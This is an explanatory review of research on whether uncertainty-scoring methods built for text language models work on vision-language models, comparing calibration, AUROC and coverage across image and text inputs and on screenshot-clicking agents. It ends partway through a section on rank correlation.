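# How well text uncertainty methods transfer to vision-language models: the comparative evidence

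## How uncertainty is scored when a model answers questions about images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Its answers read equally well whether they are right or wrong, so a user cannot easily tell from an answer alone whether it is correct. An uncertainty score is a number that is higher when an answer is more likely to be wrong. A system can use the score to decide when to withhold an answer, pass the question to a person or try a stronger model. Researchers developed most methods for computing these scores on text-only language models, and the methods do not necessarily work when the input includes an image.

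### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model might be given a photograph of a kitchen table and asked, "How many cups are on the table?" The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the photograph passes through a vision encoder and a projector before a language model produces the answer. The vision encoder is a neural network that cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The projector converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are in the format the language model expects. The language model receives the visual tokens along with the question's tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

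Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical family of VLMs, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL. The models' projector, a two-layer network, merges each 2×2 block of encoder features into one visual token. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of visual tokens as the image's height times its width in pixels, divided by 16 × 16 × 4, so an 896 by 896 image becomes 784 tokens. Each token covers a square 32 pixels wide, and a cup at the far end of a table may fill only one or two of these squares.

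The language model processes the whole sequence once (the prefill stage) and then produces the answer one token at a time (the decode stage). At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the cups it might give 0.60 to "4", 0.25 to "5", 0.10 to "3" and the rest to everything else. The system either takes the likeliest token or draws one at random. A setting called temperature governs the draw: near zero, the likeliest token almost always wins, while at 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities. For an image $v$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

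$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid v, q, y_{<l}).$$

This is the formula for a text-only model with $v$ added, so text methods run on a VLM almost without modification. They may not work well, however, because the encoder outputs vectors rather than probabilities, with no estimate of how clearly it captured the cups. Uncertainty about the image can affect a score only if it flattens the next-token distribution, makes sampled answers vary, or produces a pattern in the model's internal vectors.

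### Where an error can enter

Counting is still a fair test of a VLM. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), the best of six frontier systems, GPT-6 Astra, scored 82.7 on the counting benchmarks, compared with 94.0 for humans. Suppose a model answers "4" when there are five cups.

A model may answer wrongly because it misread the image. When counting cups, for example, it may miss a fifth cup half hidden behind a jug or mistake it for a bowl. This is a perceptual error, as opposed to one caused by missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of flawed reasoning chains, classifies misidentified objects, misjudged spatial relations and misread symbols as perceptual errors. It separates these from errors of knowledge, errors of reasoning and misunderstandings of the question, such as counting every cup in the kitchen when asked about only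 some of them.

A model can get a question about an image wrong because it fails to recognise what is shown or because it lacks a fact about it. Missing knowledge hardly matters for counting cups, but it would matter for naming the factory that made them. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separate the two failures with a series of tests. They first check whether the model accepts the true name of the pictured object and rejects three false ones. If it passes but still gets the original question wrong, they ask again with the name written into the question. A right answer then means that the model had the fact but could not reach it from the picture, while a wrong answer suggests that the fact was missing. The researchers warn that these labels are based on how the model behaves in the tests and do not establish the cause of an error.

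In a reasoning error, a model sees the image correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. For example, if there is a mirror behind a table, a model can find every cup and every reflection, then count the reflections as extra cups. Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PhysCount*, collected 546 photographs with mirrors and glass. They asked 40 models several related questions about each target, including how many appearances there were, how many physical objects, and how many objects were visible both directly and in reflection. The best model got every question about a target right in 13.36% of cases, compared with an average of 95.98% for five people. Counting appearances was the easier part. This kind of error falls between perception and reasoning, so assigning it to either category is more or less arbitrary.

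Finally, the model may have answered from language habit without using the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on images of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. The models identified and counted perfectly on the original images. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version. Such errors should be the hardest for an uncertainty score to catch, because a strong habit tends to produce a high probability and the same answer each time the model is sampled.

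A model can also answer correctly from habit, without using the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and found that four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. An uncertainty score that rates such answers as safe gets full credit, even though the result doesn't measure anything about how the model uses images.

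How often each kind of error occurs depends on the questions. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, researchers attributed 53% of 8,573 failures from 24 models to perception, 41% to inferring what the image only implies, and 5% to abstract reasoning. But an error that looks like a failure of perception can occur after the network has registered the objects. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal vectors of four VLMs and could often recover the true count when the model had given a wrong one. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same for stones on a Go board, where the encoder captured the objects but the model failed to turn an internal quantity into the right number word.

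### Four families of score

The families of methods come from work on text. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues) each group them slightly differently. The numbers of model runs per question below follow *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026), except for probes, which that study leaves out.

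Token-level methods compute a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer, for example from the entropy (the spread) of each next-token distribution. They require access to those probabilities but no extra model runs, except that a score computed at a different temperature may need one.

Sampling methods draw several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. The best known, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. These methods can work from the text of the answers alone, but drawing ten samples in addition to the answer being scored takes eleven runs instead of one, and a second model has to judge which answers match.

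Self-report methods prompt the model to assess its own answer. Verbalized confidence is a number the model generates in its text, so it requires only that text and adds almost no computation. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when it is shown its answer and asked whether it is true or false, which requires token probabilities and one more run of the model.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, the vectors inside the network, to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. It needs access to those vectors and, for training, answers already marked right or wrong. Once trained, it can score each new answer with almost no extra computation.

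The scores researchers can compare depend a good deal on their access to the model. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) uses nine scores taken from text models, but it could compute only four of them, all from the sampling family, for Google's closed Gemini models. Comparing all four families requires a model that exposes its hidden states, which in practice means an open-weight one.

### Measuring whether a score is any good

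Every measure starts from correctness labels, the right-or-wrong marks given to the answers. Here are five invented answers with their scores.

| Answer | Correct? | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.10 |
| B | yes | 0.30 |
| C | no | 0.40 |
| D | yes | 0.60 |
| E | no | 0.80 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. In the table, the two wrong answers (C and E) and three right ones (A, B and D) make six pairs. E scores above all three right answers, and C scores above A and B but below D, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The name stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right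 answers flagged as the score threshold varies. The area under that curve equals the chance defined above. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score in the table would not change it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at the values themselves. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

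$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr|.$$

If confidence is one minus the score and the answers are split into two bins at 0.5, D and E fall in the lower bin, with a mean confidence of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.50. A, B and C fall in the upper bin, with a mean confidence of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.67. The weighted gaps are 0.08 and 0.04, so the ECE is 0.12. With one answer per bin, it would be 0.36, so the choice of bins can change the ECE considerably when there are few answers. ECE also requires confidences between 0 and 1. Entropy can exceed 1, so researchers must first fit a conversion from entropy to probability on separate labelled answers.

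A score can have a low ECE and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, and 900 of them are right. All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0. The AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs. Every pair is tied and counts as half, so the AUROC is 45,000/90,000 = 0.5, no better than chance. A score can also have a perfect AUROC and a very poor ECE, as it would if the model gave 2% confidence to each of the same right answers and 1% to each wrong one.

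Coverage at risk, the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its error rate at or below a set limit, comes closest to what someone running the system wants to know. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) applied it to questions about images. If the system accepts the five answers in order from the lowest score to the highest, its error rate is zero after A and B, one in three after C, one in four after D and two in five after E. Coverage is therefore 2/5 at a 20% risk limit and 4/5 at a 25% limit.

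Coverage at a fixed risk limit depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of its confidence score. With a perfect score, the system can answer every question the model gets right, a share $a$ of the total, plus as many wrong ones as the limit $r$ allows. As Seifi and colleagues note, coverage is then $a/(1-r)$, capped at 1. A model with 60% accuracy can thus reach at most 75% coverage at 20% risk. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has full coverage at that limit, even though its score does not distinguish between answers. At a 5% limit its coverage drops to zero, because no threshold can separate its answers.

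### Three meanings of transfer

Saying that a text method "transfers" to VLMs can mean that its uncertainty score still tends to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones when the input is an image. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on image questions is evidence of this. A method whose AUROC fell from 0.80 on text to 0.55 on photographs would no longer be useful for most purposes.

Transfer can also mean that the ranking of methods in one setting holds in another, so that the best method on text is also the best on images. Two methods could keep their order but become much less useful, for example by falling from 0.80 and 0.75 to 0.56 and 0.54, or they could swap places while both stay useful. The ranking also varies within text. Xia and colleagues found semantic entropy among the best methods on trivia and school mathematics but not on a harder set of short factual questions. A different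 ranking on image questions is therefore weak evidence that the image caused the change, unless the comparison holds the rest of the question fixed.

In the most demanding sense of transfer, a threshold or a confidence value keeps its meaning. If 0.30 were added to every score in the table, as might happen if photographs made all of a model's distributions flatter, the AUROC would still be 5/6, but a threshold of 0.35, which used to let through A and B, would let through nothing. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) notes that thresholds set for a given level of risk do not carry over to data unlike the data used to set them. To test for this, Seifi and colleagues choose one threshold per model and method on a small mixed sample from all their benchmarks and apply it unchanged to each benchmark. Coverage at risk cannot reveal the problem because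 it is calculated by using the labels to pick the best threshold, whereas a working system's threshold has to be fixed before anyone knows which answers are wrong.

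## The same content given as text and as an image

In the most direct test of transfer, the same VLM gets each problem twice, once as an image and once as text. Researchers have run this test mainly on confidence scores and with models from 2025 or earlier. Most of those models were worse calibrated on images, but they were also less accurate on them, which accounts for much of the difference in calibration.

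### One problem in two forms

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, used IsoBench, a benchmark whose problems each come in both forms. A function appears as a plot or a formula, a network as a drawing or a table of numbers, and a chess game as a picture of the board or a list of moves. Science questions come with a diagram or a written description. The researchers asked 14 VLMs to reason step by step, then give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Seven of the models show the range of results over all the problems:

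| Model | Accuracy, picture / text | ECE, picture / text | AUROC, picture / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79.5% / 89.7% | 0.037 / 0.081 | 0.751 / 0.933 |
| o4-mini | 78.1% / 88.8% | 0.110 / 0.058 | 0.737 / 0.840 |
| o1 | 69.0% / 87.2% | 0.265 / 0.109 | 0.669 / 0.884 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% / 85.9% | 0.216 / 0.131 | 0.569 / 0.773 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.7% / 78.2% | 0.431 / 0.200 | 0.550 / 0.734 |
| InternVL3 78B | 54.1% / 76.8% | 0.412 / 0.198 | 0.546 / 0.797 |
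| Qwen2-VL 7B | 49.2% / 44.2% | 0.389 / 0.470 | 0.495 / 0.555 |

Twelve of the 14 models had a higher ECE on pictures than on text. One exception, Qwen2-VL 7B, was also the only model that was more accurate on pictures. The other, OpenAI's o3, was better calibrated on pictures despite being less accurate on them. Its calibration error on text was largely underconfidence. On the mathematics problems, o3 got 99.3% of the text versions right and had an ECE of 0.075. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can explain at most 0.007 of that.

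The text and image versions of a question are not equally hard, even when their content is the same. One chemistry question asks which of two solutions is more concentrated. The text version states that both have the same volume of solvent and the same number of green particles, while the image version adds a perceptual step because the model has to count the particles itself.

### Replacing the picture with a description

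Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite swap, from image to text, in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open-weight VLM, 4,500 questions written for photographs, then replaced each photograph with a detailed description that LLaVA had generated. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3%, and calibration worsened, with ECE rising from 0.088 to 0.254.

A description leaves out details, so some loss of accuracy was expected. To test whether missing information explained the whole loss, the researchers used an image generator to turn each description into a picture, then showed the picture to LLaVA. Accuracy recovered to 84.4% and ECE fell to 0.149. The generated picture could not contain more information about the original photograph than the description did, so LLaVA must have made poor use of the text.

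Kim and colleagues conclude that a visual signal itself matters for reliable confidence, but their evidence is weaker on questions that originally had no picture. When they generated a "helpful" image for each question in a set of school and university exam questions, ECE fell only from 0.420 to 0.395 and accuracy barely changed.

### Confidence that does not follow accuracy

Taken together, the two swaps do not show that images as such make calibration worse. In both, the form that lowered accuracy raised ECE, and by about the same amount. Simple arithmetic explains why. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the absolute values in the formula for ECE drop out, leaving

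$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its mean confidence. If it is underconfident in some bins, the sum is an upper limit. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the sum is 96.8% on pictures and 98.2% on text, a difference of 1.4 points, while accuracy differed by 24.5 points. For LLaVA, it is 97.1% with the photograph and 97.7% with the description. Confidence hardly changed in either case, so nearly all the change in ECE came from accuracy.

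This is still a failure of transfer in the most demanding sense, since a stated confidence of 97% corresponds to very different accuracy on pictures and on text. A well-calibrated model would have lowered its confidence on the format where it was less accurate. But a rise in ECE does not necessarily mean that confidence has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as Qwen2.5-VL 72B's results on the IsoBench mathematics problems show. On the text versions, its accuracy was 99.1% and its ECE was an almost perfect 0.008, yet its AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing. On the pictures, accuracy fell to 60.3% and ECE rose to 0.353, while AUROC was 0.461. The text AUROC is a rough figure because there were so few wrong answers, but there is no sign that the model's confidence was informative in either format, and it looked well calibrated on text because the problems were easy.

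Another test by Xuan and colleagues comes closer to separating the two effects. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images in many academic subjects, has a version in which the whole question is printed inside the image. All 14 models had lower accuracy and higher ECE on this version than on the one that gives the question as text. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 59.5%, and its ECE rose from 0.321 to 0.373. But no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.04, and the average change was close to zero, so the models' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

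The same benchmark also has a version with four answer options instead of ten, which serves as a control because adding options makes a question harder without changing its form. Going from four options to ten raised GPT-4.1's ECE by 0.090, while printing the question in the image raised it by 0.052. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the increases were 0.112 and 0.039.

On IsoBench, by contrast, AUROC was lower on images than on text for 13 of the 14 models, often much lower. Part of the gap comes from pooling different kinds of problems. In text form, GPT-4.1 got 99.2% of the mathematics problems right but only 51.0% of the chess problems, so it could get a high pooled AUROC simply by being less confident about chess. Its pooled AUROC on text, 0.773, is higher than its AUROC in any single domain. Within chess, its AUROC was 0.745 on text and 0.694 on images, a drop of 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the pooled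 figures. AUROC was higher on text for 11 of the 14 models on chess and 10 on network problems, but for only 8 on science and 7 on mathematics. Images probably do make confidence somewhat worse at ranking answers, but by less than the pooled figures suggest.

A third comparison used short factual questions asked with and without a picture. All 13 models tested were less accurate with the picture. ECE was worse for nine of them, but AUROC rose for seven and fell for six.

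Accuracy often changes when the same plain text is given as an image instead of as tokens. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared the two in seven models and analysed more than 5,000 errors. Images led to more calculation and formatting errors, while conceptual and reasoning errors stayed the same. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 15 models answered consistently across forms, even after controlling for errors in recognising the text, so misreading is only part of the problem. Any comparison of ECE between text and images therefore needs to report accuracy as well, and preferably AUROC within each kind of problem.

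### Models that reason with images

Xuan and colleagues sort their models into three types. Instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4.1 are trained to follow requests. Text-reasoning models such as o1 also work through a problem in words before answering. The third type, o3 and o4-mini, can also use images in their reasoning. These models were the best calibrated in most tests, and accuracy does not explain all of their advantage. On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, o3 got 56.0% right and o1 got 51.0%, but o3's ECE was 0.111 and o1's was 0.447.

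It remains unclear whether reasoning with images is the cause. Both are closed OpenAI models that differ from o1 in ways outsiders cannot inspect, as the researchers acknowledge. Kimi-VL allows a closer comparison for reasoning in text, because it comes in an instruction-tuned and a "thinking" version. On the ten-option MMMU-Pro, the thinking version's ECE was 0.059 lower, but its accuracy was 6.5 points higher, so the improvement is about what the higher accuracy alone would produce. On the IsoBench pictures, its ECE was worse, at 0.462 against 0.411 for the instruction-tuned version.

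The researchers also tried to improve calibration through prompting. They asked the model to describe the picture and rate its confidence in the description, then solve the problem with that rating in mind. This reduced Qwen2.5-VL 72B's ECE on the IsoBench pictures from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. The accuracy gain would account for about half of the drop in ECE. On the text versions, the model's ECE was 0.200 without this prompting.

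### Before and after visual training

Another way to look for an effect of images is to compare a model before and after it learns to use them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unveiling Uncertainty* with two sizes of LLaVA and with Qwen-VL, an early Alibaba model. LLaVA's developers first train only the projector, then fine-tune the projector and language model together on instructions about images. Chen and colleagues measured calibration after each stage on seven sets of image questions, taking confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. For Qwen-VL, they compared the pretrained model with its chat version.

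Expected calibration error (ECE) did not change consistently. It fell in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and question set and rose in the other 9. It fell for all three models on MMBench, a general benchmark, but rose for all three on the visual mathematics problems of MathVerse.

The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA was underconfident on all seven sets before fine-tuning and overconfident on six afterwards. On MMBench, its accuracy rose from 63.6% to 74.1%, while its mean confidence rose from 42.3% to 83.6%. ECE improved from 0.235 to 0.101, but it doesn't reflect the change from underconfidence to overconfidence because it ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Earlier work on text-only models had also linked fine-tuning to overconfidence, so the shift may have little to do with vision.

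Chen and colleagues also replaced images with descriptions generated by GPT-4V. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA was much more confident with the description than with the image. After fine-tuning, it was only slightly more confident. They reported no accuracy for this swap, so we cannot tell whether confidence matched accuracy better with the description or the image.

Studies disagree about how visual training affects a model's calibration on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues compared four VLMs with the text-only models behind them and found little change. For example, on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, ECE was 0.213 for the text model Vicuna-7B and 0.224 for the LLaVA model built on it. Kim and colleagues tested the same pair on MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, and found an ECE of 0.201 for Vicuna and 0.420 for LLaVA. LLaVA's ECE was also higher when they took confidence from semantic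 entropy (0.120, against 0.071 for Vicuna).

The disagreement is mostly about LLaVA's accuracy. Chen and colleagues reported 42.1% on MMLU and 78.5% on ARC, whereas Kim and colleagues reported 39.8% on the two combined. No mix of the two benchmarks could produce a score below both figures, so differences in prompting or in extracting the answers are a more likely explanation. Kim and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in a newer pair of models, with an ECE of 0.034 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.078 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. But the text model in that pair had no instruction tuning, so visual training was not the only difference between them.

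Whatever the cause of LLaVA's miscalibration on text, rescaling the model's probabilities with a single temperature removed much of it. Kim and colleagues fitted the temperature on 500 labelled questions, and ECE fell from 0.420 to 0.095 with no change in accuracy. Developers who can collect labelled examples in the format their system will receive can therefore correct much of its miscalibration, at least for token probabilities over fixed answer options.

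### The comparison that is missing

Researchers have hardly tried giving the same content as text and as an image with the other families of score. Chen and colleagues came closest for sampling methods. They showed a model noisy pictures of organisms and added a written description one sentence at a time. Semantic entropy fell as they added text and was generally higher for noisier pictures. They did not check whether entropy was higher for wrong answers, so the experiment gives no AUROC for either text or images.

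Methods that measure disagreement between samples may not detect when a model's answer depends on whether the same content is given as text or as an image. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a passage that contradicted what each model had answered from memory, either as text or as an image of that text. They counted a model as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer all three times. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 2.5 times as often when the passage was an image. A sampling method would find complete agreement in all of those cases. However, they computed no uncertainty scores, and the effect varied widely between models, with the LLaVA models following text more.

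*A failure of Imagination* (2026) provides the closest evidence on probes. It compared two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, with their text-only counterparts. Probes trained to predict how many shapes a piece of code would draw performed about equally well on both kinds of model, though probes trained to predict wrong answers might behave differently.

No published study appears to make the full comparison, which would ask a text-only model a set of questions, ask the VLM built on it the same questions both as text and as images, and score every answer with all four families of methods. Seifi and colleagues describe how the text methods transfer as "an open question", and their September 2026 benchmark has no text condition.

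## How the families rank, and whether the ranking holds elsewhere

No study matches text and images for all four families, so the broadest evidence on transfer comes from benchmarks that rank many text methods on image tasks. Seifi and colleagues compared methods that need no training, using models that answer questions in words. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, compared a larger set of methods, including trained probes, using models that click on screenshots. Different methods did best in the two studies, partly because each study left out the methods that did best in the other.

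### Short, sentence-length and long answers

Seifi and colleagues tested twelve open-weight models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the InternVL series and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series. The short answers came from the multiple-choice benchmarks ScienceQA and MMMU, and from MM-Vet, where the models answered briefly in their own words. FSVQA requires a full sentence. The long answers came from LLaVA-Bench and from a second run of MM-Vet with an instruction to answer in detail. The table shows the best AUROC in each family, averaged over the models, and the number of model runs per question, including the one that produces the answer.

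| Family and best method | Short | Sentence | Long | All benchmarks | Cost (forward passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level: entropy | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Sampling: kernel language entropy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 11 |
| Self-report: P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 2 |

The entropy comes from an extra run at temperature 1, because the low temperature used for answering leaves little entropy to measure. Kernel language entropy uses the same ten samples as semantic entropy but measures how similar they are in meaning instead of sorting them into groups.

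Kernel language entropy has a narrow lead on short answers because of MM-Vet, where it scored 0.81 and token entropy scored 0.74. Token entropy was slightly ahead on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, with 0.79 against 0.78 on ScienceQA and 0.72 against 0.68 on MMMU. Models asked the same multiple-choice question ten times often give the same answer each time, which leaves sampling methods like kernel language entropy little variation to measure.

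These benchmarks differ in more than answer length, but MM-Vet allows a direct test of length because the researchers ran the same 218 questions twice, asking for brief answers and then detailed ones. Accuracy was similar (55.4% for brief answers and 54.6% for detailed ones), but the ranking of the methods changed substantially. With detailed answers, token entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while P(True) rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Kernel language entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.75 but still ranked first. Seifi and colleagues suggest that a long answer dilutes the signal from any single token, and that a one-word answer gives the model little to judge when it checks itself.

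Removing the options from ScienceQA and MMMU changed the format while keeping the answers short. Accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, but token entropy, semantic entropy and kernel language entropy stayed within 0.03 of one another in both formats. This supports the paper's argument that answer length matters more than format in determining which method does best.

There is less evidence for sentence-length answers, where P(True)'s lead comes from one set of 200 questions. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions but counts for half of the average for long answers.

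### Picking the method by length

Seifi and colleagues used these results to design a system that applies token entropy to answers of five words or fewer and P(True) to longer ones. The two scores have different scales, so the system converts each into an estimated probability of error. None of its methods requires training, but the conversion is fitted on up to 60 labelled questions per benchmark.

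An optional third run asks the question again and tells the model to return "unknown" if it cannot answer confidently. If it returns "unknown", the system marks the original answer as uncertain, whatever the other score was. On its own, this check ranks answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60, because it only divides them into two groups. But it catches some errors that the other scores miss.

Choosing the method by length gave an average AUROC of 0.74, the same as kernel language entropy, with less than a fifth of the compute. Adding the abstention check raised the average to 0.79, with most of the gain on short answers (0.76 to 0.81) and sentences (0.72 to 0.79). The recipe's AUROC advantage over kernel language entropy, the best single method, therefore comes entirely from the check. Kernel language entropy was not tested with the check and might have improved by a similar amount.

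The researchers chose the recipe after seeing the methods' results on these benchmarks, so it could do worse on new questions. But the exact choice of methods does not seem to matter much. Using semantic entropy or kernel language entropy for long answers gave an AUROC of 0.78 with the check and took about twice as much computation.

### How much a system could answer

An AUROC of 0.79 sounds respectable, but coverage shows how little of the work a system could safely take on. Even a perfect score cannot lift coverage above the ceiling of $a/(1-r)$, for accuracy $a$ and risk limit $r$, because adding a share $w$ of wrong answers to the right ones brings the error rate to $w/(a+w)$. At a risk limit of 20%, the best single methods fell well below that ceiling:

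| Answers | Model accuracy | Ceiling on coverage | Best coverage reached | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62.0% | 0.78 | 0.51 (kernel language entropy) | 66% |
| Sentence | 68.7% | 0.86 | 0.65 (P(True)) | 76% |
| Long | 55.6% | 0.70 | 0.36 (P(True)) | 52% |

The average for short answers combines two very different results. On ScienceQA, where accuracy averaged 84.9%, coverage was at least 0.90 for almost every kind of score. This is weak evidence that the scores work, because average accuracy was already above the 80% that the limit requires. The scores helped least on MMMU, where they were most needed. Accuracy there averaged 45.8%, so the highest possible coverage was 0.57, but P(True) reached 0.20 and kernel language entropy only 0.08.

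The length-based recipe had an average coverage of 0.48, only slightly above the 0.46 for kernel language entropy, and the abstention check did not change its coverage. To raise coverage, a method has to find the wrong answers that look most reliable. The check instead ranks doubtful answers last, and most of those were probably outside the accepted group already.

Recalibration did not solve the problem either. After Seifi and colleagues converted every score into a probability of error, the methods' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.11 to 0.13, no better than the 0.11 from predicting the average error rate for every answer.

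With one threshold fixed in advance for all benchmarks, kernel language entropy accepted a correct answer or flagged a wrong one 70.2% of the time. Accepting every answer would have been right 61.0% of the time, and the recipe with the abstention check was right 74.6% of the time.

A threshold can transfer badly even when the ranking holds up. On ScienceQA, P(True) had a good AUROC of 0.77, but its decisions were right only 64.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% for accepting every answer. It must therefore have flagged correct answers amounting to at least a fifth of the set. With the same threshold, P(True) had the best result of any method on the harder MMMU questions, at 66.6%.

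### Models that click on screenshots

Kumar and colleagues' benchmark, ARGUS (June 2026), covers a different kind of answer. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and returns the coordinates of a click. The click is right if it lands inside the box around the intended button or menu item, so the researchers, unlike Seifi and colleagues, did not need a second model to mark the answers.

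ARGUS covers 27 methods in seven families. Four are the families described earlier, though the probe family here also includes density methods, which measure how far a hidden state lies from those of a reference set. The fifth family consists of hybrids, which mostly combine token probabilities with agreement between samples. The sixth bases its scores on attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens. Methods in the seventh reword the instruction or slightly alter the image and check whether the click moves.

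The researchers ran all 27 methods on four open-weight models and four sets of screenshots. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 72B, are general-purpose VLMs, while UI-TARS and POINTS-GUI specialise in operating software. For each combination of model and dataset, they fitted the probes on 20% of the examples and tested them on the rest, over 50 random splits. The next table takes each family's best method on each dataset and averages the results over the four datasets. This slightly overstates every family's performance, since nobody knows the best method in advance.

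| Family | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | UI-TARS 7B | POINTS-GUI 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and density | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Hybrid | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Token-level | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Sampling | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Altered inputs | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Self-report | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

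A probe or density method came first in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Hybrids came first in two of the others, both with UI-TARS, and token entropy came first in the third by 0.001. Probes were furthest ahead on difficult screenshots of professional software. With POINTS-GUI, for example, the best probe scored 0.881 on these screenshots, compared with 0.780 for the best method from any other family.

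This result reflects particular methods more than the family as a whole. If all the methods in a family count equally, probes and density methods come first in only one of the 16 combinations, while hybrids come first in nine. A simple distance measure, whose AUROC never rose above 0.58, lowers the average for probes and density methods. A corrected version, which subtracts a background distance, did much better in every combination.

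The researchers had no access to token probabilities, hidden states or attention for the closed models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which left eight methods. The best method in six of the 12 combinations was the share of sampled clicks that landed near the chosen one. The researchers class this as a hybrid, but in ARGUS it measures only agreement between samples. Verbalized confidence was best in the other six, although its family, self-report, was the weakest on average for the open models.

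Gemini accounts for three of those six wins, including the highest AUROC in the study, 0.966 on the easiest set of screenshots. But Gemini got only 44.7% of the clicks right on that set, compared with 88.3% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Of 273 scored responses, 148 had the maximum uncertainty, and only 2% of those were correct. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a genuine signal. They also report that about half of Gemini's responses lacked the confidence figure the prompt had asked for. That is close to the share with maximum uncertainty, so part of the result may come from incomplete responses rather than from an ability to detect errors.

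The researchers also allowed the closed models only one attempt and no tools. Under these conditions, GPT-5.4 got 36.7% of clicks right on the professional software, compared with a published 85.4% when it can crop and enlarge the screenshot. An uncertainty method that works well on the errors from a single attempt may work less well on the errors that remain after the model has zoomed in.

### How far one ranking predicts another

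To measure whether rankings carry over, Kumar and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For $n$ methods without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

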